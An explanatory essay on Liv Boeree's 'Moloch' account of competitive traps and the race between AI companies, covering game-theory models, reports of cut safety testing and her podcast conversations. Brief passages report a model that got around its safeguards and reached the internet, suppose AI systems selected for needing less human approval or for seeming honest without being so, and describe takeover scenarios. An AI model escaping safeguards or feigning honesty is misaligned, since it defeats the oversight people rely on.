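# Liv Boeree on Moloch and the AI race: her TED talk and Win-Win videos

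## The idea of Moloch and Boeree's first films

Liv Boeree is a British science communicator and former professional poker player. In her films, talks and podcast, she often discusses a kind of trap in which competitors all do something harmful because each expects the others to do it anyway. She calls the force behind such traps Moloch, after the god of child sacrifice in the Hebrew Bible, and used the idea in a 2023 TED talk to explain the race between AI companies.

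Boeree earned a first-class degree in astrophysics at the University of Manchester and learned poker in 2005 as a contestant on a television show. She won a European Poker Tour title in 2010 and a World Series of Poker bracelet in 2017. By 2014, as she recounts in *About Me*, she had begun to wonder whether she wanted to spend her life on a game she could win only if someone else lost. That year she and three other players founded Raising for Effective Giving, which has raised over $12 million from the poker world for causes such as deworming, farm animal welfare and AI safety. She retired from professional poker in 2019 to work on problems like these full time.

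### A thousand fish farms

Boeree found the name in Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a long essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. The essay is about what Alexander called multipolar traps, situations where several competitors each make the move that is best for them, and all end up worse off than if none had made it.

Game theorists call the two-player version the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and invite each to inform on the other. Suppose each will serve one year if both keep quiet and five if both inform. If only one informs, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. Informing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the partner does, from one year to none if the partner keeps quiet and from ten years to five if the partner informs. So both inform and serve five years, when they could have served one by keeping quiet.

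Alexander's essay gives fourteen examples. One is a story about fish farming from his earlier polemic against libertarianism, reposted in full on Slate Star Codex as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). He liked the story so much that he joked a new edition of the FAQ would be just this example pasted two hundred times.

A thousand identical farms, each with its own owner, share a lake. In clean water, each would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste pollutes the lake enough to cost every farm $1 a month, so together the waste wipes out their profits. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. All the owners install it, the water clears, and each farm earns $700 a month. Eventually one owner, whom Alexander calls Steve, gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off.

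| Filters switched off | Monthly profit, filter on | Monthly profit, filter off | All farms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

(The totals and the row for 300 farms follow from Alexander's figures by arithmetic.)

Steve saves $300 and loses $1 to his own extra waste, a gain of $299. Any other owner who copies him gains the same $299, however many have already done so, so no one ever gains by switching a filter back on. Each switch also costs the other 999 farms $1 apiece. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it an externality. Here it is large enough that the lake as a whole loses $700 each time an owner gains $299. Once more than 300 filters are off, even the owners who switched theirs off earn less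 than they did when everybody filtered. If only one owner still filtered, that owner would lose $299 a month.

Steve sees what will happen and proposes a pact to filter. Every owner signs except Mike, who now earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the signatories start to stop filtering again. An owner earns the most by staying outside a pact that all the others have joined. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because waste drifts across boundaries. Alexander concludes that someone must have the power to make the owners filter, and he cites the collapse of Canada's northern cod fishery as a real case in which nobody enforced restraint.

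### What Alexander took from "Howl"

Moloch is a metaphor that Alexander took from Allen Ginsberg's 1955 poem "Howl". After describing friends destroyed by madness and drugs, Ginsberg blames Moloch in a long string of curses. Sevart (2021), in *Poetry and Theodicy*, interprets this Moloch as more an ideal than a deity, one that appears as war, murder, greed and ignorance. Ginsberg may have drawn on a film as much as on the Bible. Language Log, in *"Moloch's bargain"?*, traces the idea to Fritz Lang's *Metropolis*.

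Many commentators think Ginsberg meant capitalism. Alexander agrees that capitalism is a big part of it but finds that it doesn't quite fit. He is interested in a question he hears behind the poem: if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it? He answers that nobody has to. He imagines a country with two rules. Every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this system, but it lasts because the others would kill the first person to stop. Alexander doesn't suppose that anyone believes in the demon, but he writes that picturing the system as an agent helps to show how far it is from being one.

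Alexander draws a general law from such cases. When people compete hard for one thing, sooner or later they get a chance to gain a little more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest must follow or drop out. Once everyone has followed, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up. His example is a colony of rats on an island. At first they have food to spare and make art. Once the island is full, a sect that gives up art to forage survives a little better than its neighbours, and after some generations no rat makes art. He argues that a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay higher wages is in much the same position if cheaper rivals would take its customers.

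At its limit, the process leaves only competitors who have given up everything that does not help them win. Alexander identifies four things that slow the process: spare resources; physical limits, since exhausted workers produce little; the need to please customers and voters; and coordination through enforceable agreements. He expects technology to weaken the first three. For instance, a coffee plantation with robot pickers no longer has to offer wages that attract workers.

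Alexander's own solution is to build a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability, that shares human values and is so far ahead of all rivals that it can end the competition for good. He calls it a Gardener. He rejects the idea of a society that walls itself off under a strong ruler, because outsiders would go on competing with it and the ruler might be a Stalin. But somebody would have to build the Gardener with competitors close behind, and Alexander himself thinks that several such machines arriving together would doom everyone.

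### Beauty filters and clickbait

Boeree's first films on Moloch were *Moloch: The Beauty Wars*, about photo filters on Instagram, and *Moloch: The Media Wars*, about clickbait. Both were online by 30 March 2023, when she linked to them in the description of *Misalignment, AI & Moloch* (2023), her long conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger. He is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which works on public understanding of catastrophic risks. Boeree had already discussed Moloch in August 2022 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Liv Boeree*, an interview with a chapter on the subject.

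She explained the beauty example to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). Boeree would upload a photo of herself that she liked, run it through one of the app's free filters, and then find that she no longer liked the original. She believes almost all women would say that filters make them feel no better about themselves, though she offers no survey. But more attractive pictures get more likes, and likes bring followers, so anyone who hopes to become an influencer has a reason to use the newest filter. Boeree calls the filters beauty weapons. They give no one an advantage once everybody has them, and many people end up disliking their own faces.

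This trap is much looser than the lake. Boeree told Greenberg that she gained followers by taking a public stand against filters, whereas no fish farmer gets richer by running a filter in the lake. She accepts that the trap is looser, and says that traps vary in tightness. She puts the Cold War at the tight end, since a government that saw its enemy build a hundred warheads could hardly stop at ten.

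Boeree's argument about clickbait starts with the internet, which let anyone become a publisher. She welcomes that in some ways, but it also meant that far more people were competing for the same hours of attention. Headlines draw the most clicks when they are inflammatory or tell a group what it already believes. Editors who prefer sober headlines lose readers to editors who don't, and Boeree blames the result for much of the culture war online. Social media companies compete with each other in the same way, because they earn money from the time people spend on their platforms.

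Competition for readers can hurt readers, even though competition among bakers gets people better bread. Boeree attributes this to the difference between what holds people's attention and what they are glad of afterwards. On Instagram, her finger keeps swiping for the next video, but later she regrets the two hours she spent watching cats. In Alexander's terms, the third brake has failed, because the companies are competing to supply something that no longer matches what their customers value.

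### How Boeree's Moloch differs from Alexander's

Boeree says that Alexander's essay inspired her to start making videos about the problem. She has changed the idea along the way, though.

Boeree uses the word more narrowly than Alexander does. She calls Moloch the god of unhealthy competition and, for simplicity, reserves the name for systems in which many parties compete for something. Alexander's country of electric shocks doesn't clearly fit, because nobody there is trying to beat anyone else, and if all the citizens stopped at once, none of them would have a reason to start again. On the lake, by contrast, even if everyone started running their filters again, owners would begin switching them off as they did before.

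She is also fonder of competition than he is. Her examples of healthy competition include the Olympics, the rival teams at the physics laboratory CERN who found the Higgs boson, and companies that get rich by building a better product. She told Clearer Thinking that whether competition is healthy depends on whether each player's incentives line up with the good of the whole. The same contest can be healthy or unhealthy. Boeree imagines a runner with thirty opponents, each of whom has a 5% chance of being on drugs. The chance that at least one of them is cheating is then almost 80%, so the runner may conclude that the race is already unfair and dope too. This can happen even if all thirty are clean, because the runner doesn't know what they are doing.

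Alexander counts markets and elections among civilisation's greatest advances because they can make competition serve people. But he thinks this arrangement is fragile, and he pictures the alternative to a trap as a garden under a single gardener. Boeree's alternative is a better game, which she personifies as a second god called Win-Win, also the name of her podcast.

Alexander insists that a trap needs no greed. In his examples, Steve is merely tired of paying a bill, and the clothing manufacturer may be a kind employer with bad options. Boeree agrees that nobody has to enjoy doing harm, but she adds that it often takes a few people selfish enough to make the harmful move first. She describes her younger self as pathologically competitive and miserable whenever she didn't win, and suspects that this is why she can play Moloch so well. Her addition matters for choosing a remedy. If incentives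 alone cause the harm, a more generous fish farmer just goes broke sooner, and only new rules can help. But persuading or shaming a few selfish people might be enough if they are the ones who start it. Boeree wants to try both approaches, although she admitted to Greenberg that either way of reforming the media looked impossible to her.

Boeree also has her own reason for using a demon. She argues that a villain with a name and a face is easier to picture than terms such as "tragedy of the commons", "arms race" and "coordination problem", which also overlap heavily, so she dresses up as Moloch in her videos. Greenberg agreed that it is easier to rally people against an enemy than against an abstraction. Alexander, however, used the demon to make the point that nobody is in charge, and a scheming character on screen may give viewers the opposite impression. The legend that Boeree and Alexander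 both tell, in which worshippers burn their children in exchange for victory in war, also encourages that impression. The laws against Moloch in Leviticus mention no such bargain.

### How much the idea explains

Greenberg asked Boeree whether Moloch was a source of many of the world's biggest problems. She replied that it was "arguably" *the* source. She gave the example of companies that burn the cheapest fuel, which is usually the dirtiest, because their rivals do. Another was cattle farmers on the edge of the Amazon, who clear forest that a neighbour would otherwise clear. She also listed the spread of clickbait and the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

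Greenberg raised some cases that seemed not to fit. A serial killer who enjoys hurting people is not responding to anyone's incentives, and Boeree agreed to leave sadism out. She was less sure when he asked about harmful beliefs, such as a religious doctrine that tells followers to kill civilians. Ideas compete for followers, she said, and one that spreads well without being good for anybody might count as Molochian. As for dictatorship, she said that a cruel one-party state could be the end point of a ruthless contest for power, but a benevolent one would not be Molochian because its outcome is desirable.

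If a competition counts as Molochian whenever it turns out badly, then it is nearly true by definition that Moloch causes bad outcomes. The more substantive claim is about incentives: people do things they would rather not do because their rivals will do them. That has to be shown case by case, and it will not always hold. A factory with no competitors may still pour fumes over a town because the harm falls on the town. Rivalry can make such pollution worse without being its original cause. Alexander's own FAQ lists coordination problems as one of four ways markets fail, alongside externalities, irrational choices and lack of information.

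Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), which goes through Alexander's list of traps and finds that in nearly every case the predicted ruin hasn't happened. Coffee is not regularly poisoned. Players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often cooperate. Local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike, and the United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little on their armies. Mowshowitz offers these as one-line observations, without data, and they do not refute Alexander's forecast, since Alexander also thinks the present is an unusually comfortable time. But they are evidence against assuming that people must already be making every sacrifice that would make them more competitive.

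In the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz explains the discrepancy by arguing that real competition must be imperfect, since perfect competition would destroy everything except the thing people compete for, and plenty of other things survive. By perfect competition he means the economist's model, with many sellers of an identical product, full information and free entry. Alexander's lake comes close to these conditions, and the trap depends on them. If three owners held the same thousand farms, about 333 each, an owner who switched off one filter would still save $300 but would now lose $1 on each of 333 farms, so all three would keep their filters running without any pact. With four equal owners, the loss would be only $250, so the trap would return.

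Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* disputes another assumption, that people are wholly selfish, and suggests that the outcome would change if they were 95% selfish. It wouldn't change on the lake, at least if being 95% selfish means valuing a dollar of other people's profit at five cents. Switching off a filter gains an owner $299 and costs the neighbours $999, which such an owner would feel as a loss of only about $50. To keep the filter on, the owner would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about thirty cents. Small amounts of decency may still matter a great deal where people deal with each other repeatedly and know who cheated. Boeree told Greenberg that gossip probably evolved to help people know this.

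Mowshowitz makes one exception to his optimism. He writes that people have held off Moloch every day so far, but that this will not work against an AGI or any other optimiser of comparable strength. Because the exception concerns such a system once it is built, it leaves open whether the companies trying to build one are as constrained as the thousand owners on the lake or have as much room to behave well as most businesses seem to.

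## The 2023 TED talk: why AI companies would cut safety

Boeree believes that AI companies have little freedom to behave well. She argued this in October 2023 at a TED conference on AI, in a talk that TED put online on 9 November as *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*. She repeated the argument in January 2024 on *Ground Truths*, the podcast of Eric Topol, a cardiologist who had met her at the conference.

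Boeree starts the talk with competition that works, such as carmakers trying to outdo each other on safety. She then turns to beauty filters, clickbait, plastic pollution and deforestation, which she sees as traps of the same kind. She told Topol that packaging companies don't want plastic in the sea. But a chief executive who could pay for cleaner packaging expects competitors to use the cheap kind, leaving the sea in about the same state anyway. She also described a stadium where a few people near the front stand up for a better view. The people behind them have to stand too, and soon the whole crowd is standing and sees no better than before.

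After telling the legend of Moloch, Boeree turns to AI. Companies are racing for computing power, funding and talented researchers, and the pressure to go fast makes them cut back on whatever slows them down, above all safety testing. A chief executive may think the company could build a very powerful AI safely if it took its time. But if it does, a less careful company may release its own system first, so the chief executive speeds up and becomes less careful too. OpenAI had itself warned in its charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

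Boeree adds that most AI companies must satisfy investors who want results soon, whatever the company's mission. The sums invested have grown since she spoke. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic would need ever better models to justify their planned share prices. When Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for feedback, an alignment and game theory researcher praised nearly all of it but doubted the part about what leaders could do, because leaders who refused to race might lose their jobs. The researcher suggested that the important factor is how much a leader would lose by holding back, perhaps together with how willing the leader is to do it.

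### Making Google dance

In the talk, Boeree quoted a remark about Google by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, without naming him: "I want people to know we made them dance". She told Topol that the remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning poker and needed an almost psychopathic will to go after her opponents' money.

Boeree has no objection to that attitude at a poker table. Poker has clear rules, everybody at the table has chosen to play, and the losses hardly affect anyone else. None of this is true of a race to build AGI, where people who never agreed to play could also lose. She therefore sees two problems, the mindset of some of the people in charge and the trap they are in. She knows and respects some of the chief executives, but she thinks even perfectly enlightened ones would still face the trap.

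Her argument assumes that aligning powerful AI and preventing accidents is not trivially easy. If it were, she told Topol, she would want more competition, because it would bring the benefits sooner. She wants less because she has seen no compelling argument that AI development is heading in a good direction, and moving faster in a bad direction would make the outcome worse. She disagrees with the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who are much less worried about controlling AI, though she hopes they are right.

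Boeree cited GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as evidence that AI is hard to control. OpenAI had tested the model for six months, yet users were finding ways around its restrictions within days of its release. This shows that long testing can miss a lot, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone could control a far more capable system, and Boeree herself said that GPT-4 was no obvious threat to humanity. She puts more emphasis on the stakes, and wants the builders to prove that a gamble is safe when it could kill bystanders.

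But easy alignment alone would not make racing harmless. If the precautions were simple but took a year, a company could still gain a year by skipping them. The trap disappears only if being careful sets a company back little compared with what it gains.

### Two games for two labs

A simple game between two AI companies, or labs, shows how much the outcome depends on those costs. Each lab can be careful or fast. In each cell below, the first number is Lab A's score and the second is Lab B's, and higher is better.

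| Prisoner's dilemma | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The labs are in the same position as the two suspects. Each lab does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both were careful. Promises don't help, because each lab would still race even if it were certain the other would be careful.

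Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster that also hurts the lab responsible.

| Stag hunt | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each lab now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or races, so if both are careful, neither has a reason to change. With these numbers, a lab should be careful whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful, so that much trust on both sides is enough to keep both labs careful.

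Boeree's careful chief executive could be in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The executive speeds up for fear of what others will do, which is how cooperation fails in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the executive would speed up even without that fear.

Which game the labs are playing depends partly on the size of the risk. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, but each lab that races has some chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing, then racing against a careful rival is worth 4 times the chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk exceeds 25%, that is less than the 3 a lab gets when both are careful. Between 25% and 50%, the game is a stag hunt. Above 50%, a lab does better to be careful even if its rival races, because a second racer would more than halve the chance of avoiding disaster.

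*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found the same three ranges in a much richer model. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader stops and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint easier, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

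These firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also counted the harm to society. Much of the harm from AI falls on outsiders, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out with the example of fake intimate images, whose victims suffer harm that the developer doesn't. The more of the damage a lab can leave to others, the closer its situation is to the prisoner's dilemma. Labs have more reason to prevent ordinary failures that annoy paying customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should make companies invest considerably in safety, because a safer product is often a better one. The same article finds that AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, which worry Boeree most.

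The labs' beliefs about the risk matter as well as the risk itself. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in Time magazine in 2023 that AI is not an arms race. In a classic arms race one side can win, but here the winner might be the AI itself, which would make rushing the losing move. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one person thinks they can sprint more safely than Bob, who might sprint too.

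That kind of confidence can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the true risk from racing is 40%, but each lab puts its own at 10%. Each then values racing against a careful rival at 3.6, which is more than the 3 it would get by being careful. At the true risk, racing is worth only 2.4. Grace is right that racing may be against a lab's own interest, but a lab that underestimates the risk this badly will race anyway.

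Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such games by having 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player moved one step by developing safely or one and a half by developing unsafely, which also earned more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

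The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful in the 90% group than in the 60% group, but found no significant difference. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's behavior, as players were substantially more likely to choose the unsafe option after the other player had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their main predictions failed, and the players were not running companies. Still, Boeree would expect players to react more to the opponent than to the danger, and if they do, trust between them might make them more careful.

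### What the racers know about each other

In Boeree's doping example, the runner cheats because of a lack of information about thirty opponents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of the AI race, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger generally becomes.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

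In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, they take fewer precautions when there are more teams or when the teams are more hostile to each other.

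If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A team with a big lead can be careful and still win, but one that knows a hostile rival is close behind drops nearly all its precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *µ* = 2, which means that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by abandoning all safety.

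| | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Public information can be safer than private information, but only when enmity is low and skipping precautions gives a large advantage.

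This doesn't refute Boeree, because her runner doesn't know whether the others are cheating, while these teams don't know how good the others are. The teams also choose their level of safety only once, so none of them can reward a careful rival or respond to a reckless one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and information has the opposite effect. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break a tacit truce.

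Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a more drastic kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. Then no lab can get ahead, and each faces all the danger its own research adds, so the labs slow down as much as they would under a common rule. A lab hurries when it knows a rival is close behind, but it has no reason to if the rival has all the same findings. Gan accepts that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

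Gan also modeled the race during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen in the labs' joint interest would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The figures are therefore an estimate of how much a common rule might achieve if the scenario is right, not evidence that labs will race.

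Having few competitors protects much less when there is a prize for coming first. On Alexander's lake, three large owners would have kept their filters on without a pact, because each would have suffered a third of the damage from its own waste. Gan's three labs also share the danger among themselves, yet they race, mainly because the first to arrive wins a commercial prize. At their racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by about 0.083. Without the prize, a lab would accept that delay for a reduction of only 0.0075.

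### Has competition shortened safety testing?

Boeree's prediction about testing soon gained support. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given testers only days to evaluate its models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to the summary in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* repeated that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this reckless.

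The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models. The company said these were nearly identical to the versions it released.

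Automation could explain some of the drop, since a week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual ones, but it doesn't explain another of the newspaper's findings. OpenAI had promised to give its models extra training to test whether they could be adapted for misuse, such as making biological weapons, but it had reportedly done so only with older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such tests and that it follows best practice. This is the kind of cut Boeree described, though it concerns only one company and the claim about its motive comes from unnamed people.

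Anthropic has cited competition as a reason for weakening a safety commitment. In February 2026 it issued a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped a 2023 promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one company paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Boeree's careful chief executive faces the same dilemma that Anthropic says it faces. The argument also suits a company that wants to keep training, so it is better evidence of how Anthropic reasons than of what would happen if it paused.

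On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so pressure from investors had not prevented a delay. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, noted that both companies acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of delaying.

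These delays count against any version of the trap in which a company that slows down at all loses the race. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better, in which a leader that takes the danger seriously can stop for a while as the others catch up. But it may not be able to stop for long. In a passage of the essay that StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still rejects a full halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

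## The Win-Win podcast: guests who extend or dispute the argument

Since 2023, Boeree has also discussed the AI race with guests on Win-Win, her interview podcast about competition. The podcast reached its fifth episode in July 2023 and had more than fifty by April 2026, with guests ranging from a tennis professional to a member of parliament. Boeree originally presented her March 2023 conversation with Daniel Schmachtenberger as part of her film series on Moloch, then retitled it *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* and eventually made it episode 0 of the podcast.

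The podcast's motto is "Don't hate the players, change the game!" It was missing from *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, the description Boeree was using in mid-2024, so she added it later. It means that harm comes more from the rules of a contest than from the people in it. Replacing Steve, for instance, would not have saved the lake in Alexander's example. But Boeree also blames selfish individuals and the mindset of some AI executives.

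### Is the economy already misaligned?

Schmachtenberger's main claim was that the world already has a misaligned superintelligence, the global capitalist economy. An unsigned summary of the conversation, *Source: Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment & Moloch*, quotes him as saying that the economy's goal is to turn "people's creativity, ideas, labor, natural resources, everything into capital". He compared it to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, with capital in place of paperclips. Nobody directs the process, which runs on the intelligence of everyone who takes part in it.

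Schmachtenberger thinks AI makes this worse because it can improve every other technology, which speeds up whatever the economy is already doing. Boeree made the same argument in mid-2023 in Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*. If AI makes companies better at marketing alcohol, it strengthens an industry she considers arguably bad for humanity, and meth dealers could use it too. AI might also help people produce more clean energy, and she didn't claim to know whether the harmful uses would outweigh the helpful ones. The warning would apply even if AI progress stopped well short of AGI.

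Boeree blames the way markets measure value. Markets respond only to what has a price, so a company that maximises profit will neglect everything else, even if nobody who works there wants it to. Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute whom she interviewed in October 2025, similarly complained that the present economy runs on a single signal, the return on money.

Fin Moorhouse, the host of Hear This Idea, asked Boeree why companies have not ruined the world, and why no single company has taken it over, if the comparison between companies and AI holds. She said she felt conflicted. She enjoys what companies make, but suspects that things would be worse without regulation and legal liability, and that today's prosperity depends partly on using up oil and rare materials that sell too cheaply.

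Moorhouse suggested another explanation, that companies are bad at optimising. Their feedback is crude and comes only every quarter, and they often can't tell which decision caused a good or bad result. They also lose efficiency as they grow, because their employees have to spend more time talking to each other. The show's notes cite research by Bettencourt and the physicist Geoffrey West, which used data on more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as headcount grows. The notes also quote the writer Gwern, who argues that companies are much stupider than the sum of their parts and face only weak natural selection, because they can't reliably copy themselves. No well-run company has spread through the business world the way fitter COVID variants repeatedly displaced the others.

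Boeree replied that she expected many of these limits to come from humans being slow and caring about status. She saw no reason why a group of AI agents would have the same troubles, and expected that adding agents would raise the output of each one. The difference could be large. If a company's profit grew in proportion to its number of employees raised to the power 0.9, a company a thousand times bigger would make half as much per employee, while with a power of 1.1 it would make twice as much.

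Boeree offered no evidence that groups of AIs scale this well, and AI agents can also duplicate work or repeat each other's mistakes. A clearer difference is that a company can run a million copies of one excellent AI worker, which it can't do with an excellent human manager.

So the objections weaken Schmachtenberger's comparison more than the case for worrying about AI. If companies are clumsy optimisers, the economy is a poor example of a superintelligence. The survival of so many badly run firms also suggests that most competition is looser than in the lake example. But companies' clumsiness may have helped limit the harm, and AI could remove that limit.

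### Natural selection among AI systems

Boeree recommended to Moorhouse's listeners the paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* by Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety. Natural selection happens wherever things are copied, the copies inherit traits but vary, and some traits lead to more copies, whether or not anyone intends the result. AI systems fit this description better than companies do, because developers can copy a successful system exactly, drop the ones that fail and build the next generation from what worked.

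A small advantage is enough for one type of AI system to become dominant. If 1% of the AI systems in use are of a type that people copy 10% more often than the others in each round, that type will be in the majority after 49 rounds and will make up over 99% after 97. If its advantage were that it pursued profit a little more ruthlessly or asked for human approval a little less often, such systems could become dominant without anyone wanting that, because each customer, like Alexander's rats, would only be trying to keep up with the others.

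Selection can also favour gentleness. People turned wolves into dogs partly by keeping the animals that were safe to live with, and customers may prefer AI systems they can trust. But customers can only select for what they can observe. If they can't tell an honest system from one that is good at seeming honest, they will reward both equally.

Boeree had interviewed Hendrycks by mid-2024. According to her description of the Win-Win episode *Dan Hendrycks*, they discussed deepfakes, malicious use and the concentration of power. The longest chapter, on arms races, lasts almost 16 minutes, while the one on rogue AI lasts less than six.

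### A race with one winner

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who resigned from OpenAI and became a whistleblower, uses tabletop exercises to explore how the race might end. Participants act out the arrival of AGI and superintelligence, as military planners act out a war. Boeree calls the exercises one of the best tools for preparing for such systems, and writes in her description of Win-Win's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2025) that many of the exercises end with one person taking over the world.

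Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that one reason to fear such an outcome is that whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AIs did all those jobs, people would lose that check on power. Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. He added that nobody can yet choose what those minds will value, because nobody has solved alignment. So a person who seemed to have won the race might not be in control either.

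An exercise is not a forecast, because players may take risks with an imaginary world that they wouldn't take with the real one, and whoever writes the rules decides how easy it is to seize power. But if the players are even roughly right about what the winner gains, the trap Boeree describes is harder to escape. A company that expects the winner to rule everyone else has good reason to feel the extreme enmity that makes teams most reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

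Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appeared together in a May 2025 episode on why nobody should build superintelligent AI. Boeree asked them why the market can't be trusted to regulate AI by itself. Part of the problem is that a company can't lose more than it owns. For example, a company worth $1 trillion could have the chance to earn $50 billion by taking a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected loss is $1 trillion for the world but only $10 billion for the company, so the gamble looks profitable. The threat of a lawsuit would not change this much, since the company could pay for only a hundredth of the damage.

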